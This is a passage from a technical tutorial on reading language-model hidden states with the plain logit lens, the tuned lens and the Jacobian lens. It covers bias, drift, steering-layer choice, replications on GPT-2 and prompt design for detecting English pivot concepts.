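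An analyst can estimate the constant by averaging $h^{(L)} - h^{(l)}$ over many positions, then add it to each state and decode again. The average should come from general text, not the experiment's own prompts. If every prompt asks for a Chinese word, the average includes the move towards Chinese, and adding it would put the answer into the states the experiment is testing.

#### Measuring bias

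Belrose and colleagues measured the effect of such errors on the vocabulary as a whole. At every position in a large sample of text, they took the lens distribution $q^{(l)}$ and the model's own output $p$. They averaged each over all positions, which gave two lists of average token probabilities, and computed the KL divergence between them:

$$\text{bias}(l) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\bar{p} \parallel \bar{q}^{(l)}\big) = \sum_t \bar{p}_t \log_2 \frac{\bar{p}_t}{\bar{q}^{(l)}_t}$$

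Suppose the model gives "flower", "花" and "the" average probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the lens gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Each of the first two tokens contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 bits and the third contributes 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4 bits, so the bias is 1.2 bits.

A layer's readout is biased if an observer could predict the direction in which it will change in later layers. A layer with no information about the context can still have zero bias if its readout matches the model's average token probabilities. In Belrose and colleagues' betting analogy, someone who knew which tokens the lens assigns too little probability could profit by betting against it. A rational forecaster's beliefs should not be exploitable in this way, so Belrose and colleagues conclude that a biased prediction trajectory does not represent a belief changing in response to new evidence.

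For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even with the last layer kept in the calculation. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens understates the average probability of the tokens the model favors by a typical factor of 16. For comparison, the outputs of Pythia 160M differed from those of Pythia 12B, a model about 75 times as large, by only 0.0068 bits, or a factor of about 1.005.

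A lens can have low bias and still give wrong readouts at individual positions. If a lens gave "flower" wherever the model was about to produce "花", and made the reverse error equally often, its average prediction would match the model's and the bias would be zero. The KL divergence at each position would reveal these errors, so both numbers are worth reporting.

For questions about language, adding up the average probabilities by language also helps. Suppose the lens gives English tokens 60% of the probability on a sample of mixed-language text, while the model's output gives them 30%. An English word in a middle-layer readout of the "fleur" prompt would then be less surprising, because the lens favors English on that model whatever the prompt. The overall bias can't show this, because it combines errors on all tokens into one number.

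### Concepts without a token of their own

A readout can rank only the tokens in the model's vocabulary, so it can't fully show a word that spans several tokens, or information that no single word expresses, such as an instruction to answer in Chinese.

As a precaution, analysts usually test only words that are single tokens. The analyst should tokenize each target exactly as it would appear after the prompt, including any leading space, and confirm that the model itself predicts that token. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used only single-token answers to measure lens accuracy on several models, but Mistral-7B still needed a tokenizer-specific fix for digits. A target with a tokenization problem like this typically scores badly at every layer, including the last.

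The lens may also miss a concept that is a single token. Billa gave Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google, five types of prompt: arithmetic, capitals, sequences such as days of the week, word transformations such as opposites, and analogies. At each layer, Billa counted how often the correct answer was the lens's top token. The count was zero for all five types at layers 0 to 15, then rose sharply between layers 18 and 24.

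To test whether the earlier states already contained the answers, Billa trained a small nonlinear network to modify each hidden state before the usual decoding. With this correction, accuracy reached 91% on sequences at layer 5 and 100% on capitals at the best layer. The plain lens never exceeded 28% on capitals.

The gap probably overstates how much the lens misses. Gemma answered only 60.1% of the capital prompts correctly, so a network that scores 100% is doing more than reading out the model's coming answer. It trained on the correct answers and could have learned part of the task from them. The network's best accuracy was higher than the model's on four of the five prompt types. A tuned lens is less open to this objection because it learns to match the model's output, right or wrong. In the same study, tuned lenses found the answers only two to five layers earlier than the plain lens.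 Billa attributes the rest of the gap to nonlinear encoding. That may well be correct, but the network may also have learned some of the answers itself.

A lens that favors common tokens can be right on 1% to 3% of prompts, even though chance accuracy is practically zero with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Billa therefore counted an answer type as visible only once accuracy passed 10%.

### The last layers of Gemma and Qwen

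The lens should be most reliable at the end of the network, where its output must equal the model's. The Gemma results do not fit this expectation:

| Prompt type | Model's accuracy | Best lens accuracy | Layer of best accuracy | Lens accuracy where the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 77.8% | 71.1% | 24 | 91.4% |
| Arithmetic | 65.7% | 68.6% | 23 | 95.4% |
| Word transformations | 62.3% | 51.2% | 24 | 76.2% |
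| Analogies | 71.6% | 45.1% | 24 | 62.1% |
| Capitals | 60.1% | 28.0% | 25 | 46.6% |

The layers run from 0 to 25. If Gemma decodes the state at layer 25, lens accuracy there must equal the model's accuracy, so the best lens accuracy at any layer can't be lower than the model's. But it is lower for four of the five prompt types.

The way the states are numbered may explain this. Software often counts the embedding as state 0, and if so, state 25 comes before the last layer's update. The figures would then mean that the last layer changes the readout a lot. On capitals, it would move the right token into first place on more than half of the prompts that Gemma answers correctly.

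Another explanation is that the normalization was applied twice. Some software returns the last hidden state with the final normalization already applied, so a lens that normalizes it again multiplies by the learned scale twice. This would do more damage in a model whose learned scale is very uneven, as it is in Gemma-2-27B, a larger model from the same family. The accuracy figures alone fit either explanation.

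Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model from Alibaba, shows a similar pattern. Its lens accuracy peaked at layer 26 for four prompt types and at layer 25 for capitals, but never at the last layer, 27. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, accuracy did peak at the last layer for some prompt types.

A peak before the last layer can also be real. On 17.2% of the arithmetic prompts that Gemma got wrong, the correct answer was the top token at layer 23, and later layers replaced it with a wrong one. The chess network in the previous section did the same on some puzzles. To tell a real decline from a coding error, the analyst has to compare the last readout with the model's actual logits on the same prompts. If they match for every token, the decline happened in the model.

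### Neurons that write in a nearly fixed basis

Drift remained the standard objection to the logit lens in 2026. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) names drift as the method's limitation, and *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) says the lens's failure at middle layers is well documented. In November, two Anthropic researchers published evidence that partly contradicts this objection.

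In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks. A neuron computes one number, its activation, from the current hidden state, then adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron at layer 28 promotes the token "John" both for a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel.

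Shone and Dunlap tested whether layers share the same coordinates by moving neurons' outputs to different layers. If every layer used its own coordinates, a vector from one layer would mean something else, or nothing, at another. They found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and they describe the neurons as writing in an approximately fixed basis.

This is good evidence against the extreme case in nostalgebraist's thought experiment, where a model rotates its vectors at every layer, because moved outputs would then lose their meaning. It is also compatible with the drifting covariances in Pythia 12B, since the variance example showed that covariance changes when layers write new information, even if every old direction keeps its meaning.

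To be readable with the logit lens, the middle layers must share a basis with the unembedding matrix, and the finding establishes only that they share one with each other. Suppose layers 1 to 20 of the toy model all use the third coordinate for "花", and only the last few layers move that information to the second coordinate, where the unembedding matrix can read it. A neuron's output moved from layer 5 to layer 15 would keep its meaning, but the lens would miss "花" at all twenty layers.

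Shone and Dunlap interpret the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which accounts for what later layers typically do with a vector. A vector can therefore have a stable meaning under the Jacobian lens without pointing towards the right token in the unembedding matrix. If the fixed basis extends to the end of the network, middle-layer neurons write in nearly the same directions that the final operation decodes, so there is good reason to read them with the plain lens. The sharp change in covariance that Belrose and colleagues often saw at the final layer is a reason to doubt that the basis extends that far, although new information could also cause such a change.

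Besides neuron outputs, a hidden state contains the embedding, everything the attention heads have added, and any outlier dimensions. These can dominate the readout even if each neuron's vector keeps its meaning. A fixed basis also doesn't correct for a constant that later layers have yet to add. For a model such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the finding makes wholesale rotation a less likely cause of a strange middle-layer readout, but constant offsets, outliers and a late change of coordinates remain plausible.

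### A checklist for a new model

Most of these checks need only the model and a few thousand positions of ordinary text, ideally in the same languages as the experiment.

1. Compare the last layer's readout with the model's actual logits. They should agree for every token, apart from rounding. Fix any difference before interpreting another layer.
2. Tokenize every target word as it would appear after the prompt. Keep the words that are single tokens and that the model itself predicts correctly.
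3. For each layer, compute the KL divergence from the final output at each position and the bias over the whole sample. Also add up the average probabilities by language.
4. Count how often each layer's top token is just the input token.
5. Find the coordinates with extreme variance and recompute the readout with them set to their averages.
6. Add the average later update, estimated on general text, and decode again.
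7. Compare the result with a trained lens at the layers that matter to the claim. If "flower" is the top token only in the plain readout, look for drift or a constant offset before concluding anything about the model's use of English.

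## Choosing between the plain, tuned and Jacobian lens

An analyst whose plain readouts fail these checks can correct the hidden state before decoding it. The three main lenses differ only in this correction. Each applies a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$, with separate values for every layer, and then the model's own output step:

$$q^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\big(U \, \text{norm}(A_l h^{(l)} + b_l)\big)$$

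In the plain logit lens, $A_l$ is the identity matrix and $b_l$ is zero, so every vector stays the same. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues learns both from the model's final output. In the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, $b_l$ is also zero, and $A_l$ describes how the final state responds on average to small changes at layer $l$. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the J-lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

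The choice of lens can determine the answer to a question about language, because the same hidden state may decode to "flower" with one lens and "花" with another.

### Training a tuned lens

The plain lens sets the later layers' contribution to zero. Belrose and colleagues first replaced this zero with a learned constant, $b_l$, then added a matrix, $A_l$, to correct for representational drift. Together, the matrix and constant form an affine map.

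Training adjusts the map to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final distribution $p$ and the readout, averaged over many positions of ordinary text:

$$\text{loss}_l = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q^{(l)})\big]$$

The model's weights stay fixed. The map is trained to match the model's output, not the correct answer, so adding facts that the model lacks would not improve the match.

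Training starts with $A_l$ as the identity and $b_l$ at zero, so the tuned lens begins as the plain lens. Training then runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total. In the smallest Llama-2 model, each $A_l$ would have about 16.8 million entries, while a separate unembedding matrix for each layer would have 131 million entries per layer. Belrose and colleagues tried separate unembedding matrices on their models and found that they took longer to train and often predicted less well.

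"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" compares lenses by perplexity, a measure of how well a distribution predicts the actual next token. A perplexity of 20 means the predictions are as uncertain as an even choice among 20 tokens. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the plain lens on every model family tested, and much lower bias. The directions with the most influence on the tuned lens also tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's own output.

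A tuned lens can often work on more than one model. Belrose and colleagues trained one on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On chat data, this lens matched Vicuna's output about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna. On general text, its divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher.

### How training on the output can erase a detour

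The final output on the "fleur" prompt is "花". If the training text contains a prompt like this, any probability that a middle-layer readout gives to "flower" increases the loss. Training therefore pushes the map to convert English intermediates into the model's final output.

The toy model shows how this can happen. Its middle state, (1.2, 0.4, 1.18), gives "flower" a probability of 0.77 under the plain lens, but its final state, (0.4, 1.6, 0.53), gives "花" a probability of 0.88. Suppose the third coordinate records the language of the requested word, with positive values for Chinese and negative values for English. For a second prompt that requires the English word, the middle state is (1.2, 0.4, −1.18), and the final state, (1.6, 0.4, −0.53), gives "flower" a probability of 0.88.

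This affine map converts both middle states into the corresponding final states, apart from rounding:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -0.51 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.51 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 \\ 0.6 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

On the Chinese prompt, the plain readout diverges from the output by 1.9 bits. The map reduces this to almost zero, which is nearly perfect by the training objective. But the mapped readout gives "花" a probability of 0.88 at a layer where the state points mainly towards "flower". This is mostly due to the map's third column, which moves probability from the English word to the Chinese one whenever the prompt asks for Chinese. The translation in this readout comes from the map, and the model does its own translation only in later layers.

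A real tuned lens can't reproduce the output this closely, because it has to fit millions of positions with a single map per layer, but it can still hide intermediate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues, who compared the lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, describe the tuned lens as skipping to the output. On a prompt that leads to "red" by way of "Mars", the tuned lens's top token was "red" from layer 38 onward (they number layers from 0 to 100 by percentage of depth). On a prompt that asks in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" appeared in the tuned readout at some layers, but always ranked below predictions of the output.

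A tuned lens is a poor choice of main tool for a study like Wendler and colleagues', which used the plain lens to look for English on the way to a Chinese answer. If a tuned readout contains no English, the model may have had no English intermediate, or training may have removed it from the readout. An English word that stays near the top is more informative, because the training objective penalizes it. Even then, the analyst has to rule out a general preference for English in the bias $b_l$.

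Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, almost all the difference between the tuned and plain readouts came from the constant $b_l$. When they removed it, the two lenses gave nearly the same distributions. The tuned lens's advantage at those layers thus came from a guess that was the same for every prompt. If most of the training text were English, such a guess would favor English words whatever the prompt.

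### Computing a Jacobian lens

A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Here, each entry gives the change in one number of the final state per unit of a very small change in one number of the hidden state. The J-lens averages these matrices:

$$J_l = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \sum_{s \le t} \frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t}(x)}{\partial h^{(l)}_{s}(x)}$$

The sum runs over every fitting text $x$ and every pair of positions $s \le t$ in it, and $N$ is the number of terms. Each term measures how a small change at position $s$ affects the final state at position $t$. The effect can appear at the same position or, through attention, at any later one. The readout is then

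$$\text{JLens}(h^{(l)}) = \text{softmax}\big(U \, \text{norm}(J_l h^{(l)})\big)$$

Gurnee and colleagues fitted their matrices on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to pretraining data. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on a sequence and store the hidden states.
2. Choose one of the $d$ coordinates of the final state and add up its values over all positions.
3. Use backpropagation, the standard way to compute slopes in a neural network, to find how that sum depends on every earlier hidden state.
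4. Average the slopes over the source positions. This gives one row of the matrix for each layer.
5. Repeat for the other coordinates, then average the matrices over all sequences.

Each sequence needs $d$ backward passes, which would be 4,096 for the smallest Llama-2 model, although software can run many of them together. On Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens with only 10 sequences found intermediates better than the other lenses, and more data improved it modestly.

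The code sums the effects on later positions, whereas the formula averages them. When all sequences have the same length, summing multiplies the whole matrix by a constant, which is 64.5 for 128 tokens. The final normalization removes this factor from the readout, but it would still change the size of any steering vectors taken from the rows of $U J_l$ without rescaling.

A sequence of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of source and target positions. The target is the same as the source in only 128 of them and comes later in the rest. The J-lens can therefore show words that the model is likely to use later in the text, even if they would make no sense as the next word.

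#### The plain lens as a special case

Setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix gives the plain lens, because the hidden state then reaches the normalization unchanged. The residual stream explains why this is a natural starting point. The final state at a position is the hidden state plus all later updates. Its slope with respect to the hidden state at the same position is therefore

$$\frac{\partial h^{(L)}}{\partial h^{(l)}} = I + \frac{\partial}{\partial h^{(l)}} \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(h^{(k)})$$

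The identity matrix $I$ comes from the part of the state that passes through unchanged. The second term is the response of the later layers, which the plain lens leaves out.

If the later layers added the same vector on every prompt, the second term would be zero, and at a single position the J-lens would be identical to the plain lens. Both would leave out that vector. A linear approximation around a typical state $\bar{h}$ shows what is missing:

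$$h^{(L)} \approx J_l h^{(l)} + \big(\bar{h}^{(L)} - J_l \bar{h}\big)$$

where $\bar{h}^{(L)}$ is the final state that $\bar{h}$ leads to. The J-lens keeps the first term and drops the constant in brackets. It can correct for drift but not for a constant offset, so an analyst still has to run the offset check on a model before trusting its J-lens.

Other choices in the method made little difference on Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues measured slopes up to the second-to-last layer by default because including the last layer sometimes added noise. They also tried holding the attention weights fixed, so that a change could affect the information the heads move but not which positions they attend to. This sometimes increased the effect of interventions.

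### Why averaging may preserve a detour

The J-lens also connects each layer to the end of the network, so it could in principle hide a detour too. A Jacobian from the "fleur" prompt alone would include the model's conversion of "flower" into "花". The J-lens instead averages Jacobians over unrelated text, which is meant to remove effects specific to one prompt and keep the effect a direction usually has.

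To compute a J-lens for the toy model, we need to specify what its later layers do. When the third coordinate is positive, they multiply the first by 1/3 and add its original value to the second. When the third coordinate is negative, they multiply the first by 4/3 and leave the second unchanged. In both cases they multiply the third by 0.45. These rules produce the two final states above.

The third coordinate acts as a switch between the two rules. A small change doesn't flip its sign, so the slopes show no effect of this coordinate on either word. The J-lens can't use it to complete the translation as the tuned lens did. How the J-lens decodes the first coordinate depends on how often the model was producing Chinese in the texts used for fitting:

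| Lens at the middle layer | "flower" | "花" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Tuned | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| J-lens, 10% of contexts Chinese | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| J-lens, 90% of contexts Chinese | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.04 |

Averaging preserves the detour through English when most contexts are English but loses it when most are Chinese, and the top word changes when Chinese contexts reach half of the total. Fitting a J-lens on prompts that translate into Chinese would therefore hide the detour, as the tuned lens does.

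The third row points to the opposite error, where fitting on mostly English text makes the J-lens readout more English than the plain one. Suppose a direction represents a flower in no particular language, and later layers turn it into the word for "flower" in the language of the text. A J-lens fitted on English text would label this direction "flower" because that is the word it usually leads to there. The readout would then suggest that the model pivots through English even if it doesn't.

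An analyst can test for this by fitting separate J-lenses on English, French and Chinese text and decoding the same states with each. If "flower" ranks first only with the English lens, the English may come from the fitting text. The test should be practical on many models, because the J-lens did well with 10 sequences on Sonnet 4.5.

The J-lens also uses a linear approximation, which describes small changes better than it describes removing or replacing a whole concept. It averages slopes across positions, and these can vary enormously in size, so a few extreme positions may dominate the average.

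### Prediction and intermediates rank the lenses differently

Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts to test how well each lens finds intermediates, including multi-step questions, arithmetic, rhyming poems and multilingual tasks. Each prompt has a known intermediate that doesn't appear in the text and isn't the next word. A lens scored a hit if the intermediate was among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, and the overall score combined the results for many values of $k$.

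The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the plain lens was small on multi-step questions and word associations but substantial on multilingual prompts, the order of arithmetic operations, poetry and typing errors. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the next token was a period or a line break, so a lens trained to predict that token was unlikely to show the concept.

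This score measures how often a lens finds the right word, but it doesn't count irrelevant words. A lens that gives a different list at every layer also has more chances of a hit than one that repeats the same list. To test whether the directions affect the model's output, Gurnee and colleagues removed each lens's direction for the intermediate from the hidden states. On the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing either of the other lenses' directions.

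The order was almost reversed for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was the most accurate at every depth, and the J-lens had the largest divergence through most of the network. The missing constant and the averaging over later positions would both contribute to the J-lens's larger divergence. Gurnee and colleagues consider this divergence a strength because they want to see the intermediates, not an early version of the output.

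The plain lens worked fairly well. From about layer 62 onward, it agreed increasingly with the J-lens and showed many of the same intermediates. The two differed most between about layers 38 and 58, where the J-lens began to show intermediates and the plain lens mostly didn't. In the first third of the network, none of the lenses produced meaningful readouts.

*J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives an independent example of the same pattern in a small open model, Google's Gemma-3-4b. On a prompt about the animal that spins webs, the J-lens showed "spiders" from layer 21 of 34, while the plain lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. A single prompt can't establish how often the J-lens shows a concept earlier than the plain lens.

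### Choosing a layer for steering

Steering means adding a vector to a hidden state to change the output. Its effect depends heavily on the layer, so researchers want to predict the best layer without trying them all. Billa tested whether a lens can identify that layer in Gemma-2-2B, using the same five types of prompt as in the accuracy tests.

For each type, Billa picked a target answer, such as "November" for sequences. The steering vector was the average hidden state on prompts with that answer minus the average on the others. Adding it to the hidden states on prompts with a different answer should make the target more probable. Billa measured this increase at all 26 layers and compared the largest increase with the increase at the layer where each lens was most accurate.

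| Prompt type | Best layer | Layer chosen by plain lens | Share of best effect | Layer chosen by tuned lens | Share of best effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 | 100% | 25 | −2% |
| Sequences | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 47% |
| Word transformations | 23 | 24 | 99.7% | 22 | 88% |
| Capitals and other geography | 22 | 25 | 0.1% | 22 | 100% |

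The plain lens matched or nearly matched the best layer for four of the five types. Billa's explanation is that a vector added late in the network reaches the output mostly through the final normalization and unembedding, which the plain lens also applies. The tuned lens shows when an answer becomes predictable, which can be several layers before a simple steering vector can change it.

Only three analogy prompts and four word-transformation prompts had the target answer, so the steering vectors for those types could be noisy. The experiment didn't include the J-lens, and its layers were chosen for single-word answers, not for broader changes such as the language of a response.

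The study also shows how a trained lens can hide a problem. At the last layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the plain lens was right on 0.2% of geography prompts and a tuned lens on 57.6%. A correct readout of the final state should need no training. The tuned lens may have been approximating a last layer that the stored state had not yet passed through, or partly undoing a normalization that the software had applied twice. Comparing the plain lens's last-layer readout with the model's logits before training a tuned lens would reveal either problem.

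### Image positions and nearest neighbors

Vision-language models convert patches of an image into vectors and place them alongside the text. A tuned lens is trained on next-word predictions, which make little sense at the image positions. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of decoding the image vectors in 15 such models.

The paper's own method compares hidden states with each other instead of using the unembedding matrix. It runs the language model on about three million image captions and stores the hidden states of the words at several layers. To decode an image patch, it finds the stored states closest in direction to the patch's hidden state and returns their words and captions. A patch's state from an early layer can match a text state from any stored layer, so the method doesn't assume that every layer uses the last layer's coordinates.

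A GPT-5 judge checked whether any of the top five words described the patch or something related to it. Averaged over all models and layers, this method gave an interpretable readout for 68% of the patches, compared with 24% for the plain logit lens and 32% for a comparison to the input embeddings. A tuned lens didn't improve on the plain one. The judge's decisions agreed substantially with human ratings on 1,020 examples.

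One image contained written words. At a position where the nearest neighbor was "couch", the plain logit lens gave "potato", a plausible next word after "couch", instead of the word in the image.

Image captions make visual words easier to find, which may account for part of the gap. The method can return only words from its collection, so if the captions were all in English, every readout would be in English. A study of pivot languages would therefore need parallel text in all the relevant languages. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the readouts affect the models' later output.

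### A poor result for the J-lens on GPT-2

An independent replication on GPT-2 small and medium found that the J-lens was worse than the plain lens at nearly every layer. It compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own top prediction on 60 prompts. The plain lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, the J-lens had a median rank of 220, against 221 for the plain lens.

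In GPT-2 small, the plain lens had median ranks between 1 and 43, while the J-lens ranked the same tokens in the thousands at early layers. The J-lens also did worse on the five tokens after the next one, although predicting later words should suit it better. At layer 9, it gave them log-probabilities about 8 to 9 nats lower than the plain lens did (8 nats lower is a probability about 3,000 times smaller).

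The first J-lens was fitted on 30 sequences, but a refit with 150 gave nearly the same result. On Sonnet 4.5, 10 sequences were enough, so a lack of data is unlikely to be the main cause. Leaving the first 32 positions of each sequence out of the fit mattered more. It improved the average rank at early layers from 8,320 to 408, though the plain lens still did much better. On Sonnet 4.5, excluding the first few positions made no meaningful difference.

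The main score measures agreement with the model's next token, and Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens to be the worst on that measure. The replication didn't test unspoken intermediates, so it doesn't contradict their main comparison. GPT-2 also especially favors the plain lens, and both versions are tiny by current standards. The result on later tokens is harder to dismiss. A lens without a constant may be badly calibrated, which would lower its log-probability score, but the result doesn't support the claim that the J-lens is better at showing upcoming words in small models.

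#### When frequent tokens inflate a rank

The replication also showed how a lens can get a good rank without using the prompt. GPT-2's final normalization ends by adding a learned offset, $\beta$. If $\hat{h}$ is the state before this addition, the logits are

$$U(\hat{h} + \beta) = U\hat{h} + U\beta$$

The second term is the same for every prompt and layer. In GPT-2 small, it had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Every readout therefore starts with an advantage for common tokens such as commas, and common tokens are often the right prediction.

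Subtracting this term worsened the median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 for the plain lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. A random order would give a median of about 25,000. Much of the plain lens's apparent success at that layer had come from word frequency, but the plain lens still did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers.

In a second test, keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens matrix made the J-lens better than the plain lens at 7 of 11 layers, but this result was misleading. Across all 60 prompts, this version had only nine different top tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The entries it kept came mainly from two outlier dimensions. Its ranks improved because it gave nearly the same list of common tokens for every prompt.

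Comparisons of lenses by rank should include a baseline that ignores the prompt and ranks tokens by frequency. Counting the distinct top tokens at each layer takes little extra work. Studies that compare languages should use words of similar frequency, because "flower" may rank above "花" partly because it is more common in the training text.

### Larger open models

Results on larger models have been more favorable. Independent researchers reproduced several of the J-lens experiments on Qwen3.6-27B with a lens fitted on 25 sequences. They left out the first four positions because the hidden states there had unusually large norms. They also fitted a J-lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model using four sequences, which took about an hour on eight high-end GPUs. That lens seemed to work reasonably well.

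Many analysts won't need to fit their own J-lens. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, an online tool for exploring model internals, offers fitted J-lenses for 36 models, up to a 70-billion-parameter Llama. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides J-lenses for eight models and pairs each lens with a variant that computes the slopes under modified backpropagation rules. It's important to find out which languages were in the text used to fit someone else's lens.

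### Words with several tokens

All three lenses can name only single tokens, which excludes most Russian words in Llama-2. Gurnee and colleagues describe a partial solution, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, another model writes short passages that lead up to the word but stop just before it. The hidden states at the end of these passages have an average, $\mu_w$. The word's vector is

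$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all words, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden states and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the inversion stable. A word scores high when the hidden state resembles those from which the model was about to write that word, allowing for directions that vary a lot anyway.

On a transcript about blackmail, the J-lens showed only "black" and "ext", while the template lens showed "blackmail". On 126 multi-step questions, the J-lens found fewer intermediates as the words got longer, but the template lens did about equally well at every length.

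The Jacobian lens, however, has some of the tuned lens's faults. Its vectors come from positions just before the model writes each word, and it sometimes shows the final answer too early. A few words also appear in its readouts on many unrelated texts. In a study comparing languages, the passages used to compute the lens would have to cover every language, with the same topics and styles in each. Otherwise, differences between the passages could look like differences between the languages.

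### Matching the lens to the question

The plain lens is a sensible first test of whether a concept passes through English, because it isn't trained to reproduce the model's answer and doesn't depend on a choice of fitting text. If the English word appears only in later middle layers, or the model shows signs of drift, Jacobian lenses fitted on several languages are the best second test. With a tuned lens, the rank of the English word is more useful than the top token, since an intermediate word may rank just below the predicted answer.

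A tuned lens is better for finding the depth at which the model's answer becomes predictable, or for comparing prediction trajectories between a base model and its fine-tuned versions. The evidence favors the J-lens for concepts that the model uses but doesn't write, at least in large models and after the first third of the layers. The plain lens is the natural choice for single-word steering near the end of the network and for almost any work on GPT-2.

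A small trial can settle which lens to use on an unfamiliar model. The analyst writes a few dozen prompts with known intermediates, keeps those that the model answers correctly, and counts how often each lens ranks the intermediate above unrelated words of similar frequency. The trial prompts should be different from those in the main experiment, because choosing the lens that shows the most English on the experiment's own prompts would bias the experiment toward the expected result.

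## Designing prompts that reveal a concept's language

The logit lens returns tokens, many of which don't belong to a single language. "An", for example, is a common word in English, French and German. Even a clearly English token is hard to interpret when the prompt is open-ended, because nobody knows which concept the model's next word will express. Wendler and colleagues solved both problems by writing prompts with one obvious next word and choosing words that they could attribute to one language. At each layer, they then needed only the probabilities of the correct word and its English translation.

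### Three tasks with a known answer

The "fleur" prompt belongs to the translation task. After three other solved examples, it ends like this:

```
Français: "montagne" - 中文: "山"
Français: "fleur" - 中文: "
```

The labels are in French and Chinese, so the prompt contains no English. The examples also remove the need for an instruction, which would have to be in some language. Wendler and colleagues drew each prompt's four examples at random from the rest of their word list.

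The repetition task has the same layout but uses one language on both sides, so the model only has to copy "花". In principle it could do this without working out what the word means.

In the cloze task, the model sees two solved examples and then fills in a blank. For "flower", the sentence describes something that grows in gardens and that people often give as a gift. GPT-4 wrote the sentences in English, and DeepL translated them into the other languages. A Chinese sentence translated from English may keep some English phrasing, which could make English words more likely in the readout. Using sentences written by native speakers would avoid this problem.

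### Choosing the words

Wendler and colleagues searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are single tokens and have a single-token English translation. They then used DeepL to translate the words into French, German and Russian, with the cloze sentences as context for words with several meanings. They dropped any word whose translation within the sentence didn't match its separate translation.

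They also dropped words that begin with the same token as their English translation. "Photograph" and the French "photographier" both start with "photo", so a readout that favors "photo" could indicate either word. This left 139 Chinese, 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

The filter only prevents overlap with English. "花" is also the Japanese word for flower, so it can't distinguish Chinese from Japanese. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) left out translation between these two languages because there was no way to tell which one a token belonged to. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used a stricter rule that no two sets of words they tracked could share a starting token, whatever their languages.

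### From token probabilities to a language score

A model can begin the same word with different tokens. It might produce "flower" in one piece, or start with "fl" and add the rest later. Wendler and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the tokens that could come first:

$$P(\text{lang} = \ell) = \sum_{t \in \text{Start}(w_\ell)} p^{(l)}_t$$

Here $w_\ell$ is the correct word in language $\ell$, and $\text{Start}(w_\ell)$ is the set of vocabulary tokens that can begin it. For English, the set contains "flower" and shorter pieces such as "f", "fl" and "flow", each with and without a leading space. For Chinese, it contains "花" and the token for the byte E8, because Llama-2 can spell out any character as a series of bytes, and the series for "花" is E8 8A B1.

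Suppose a middle layer gives the following readout for the "fleur" prompt (the numbers are invented):

| Token | Probability | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| "flower" | 0.50 | English |
| "flower" with a leading space | 0.12 | English |
| "fl" | 0.03 | English |
| "花" | 0.06 | Chinese |
| byte E8 | 0.01 | Chinese |
| "flowers" | 0.10 | neither |
| "bloom" | 0.04 | neither |
| all other tokens | 0.14 | neither |

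The English score is 0.65 and the Chinese score is 0.07. The remaining 0.28 of the probability is on tokens that begin neither word. Some of these tokens are English, but "flowers" is not a beginning of "flower", and "bloom" is a different word. In the early layers of Llama-2, where the readout is almost flat, both scores are close to zero. Scores can add up to more than one if two languages' words share a starting token, because that token counts toward both scores.

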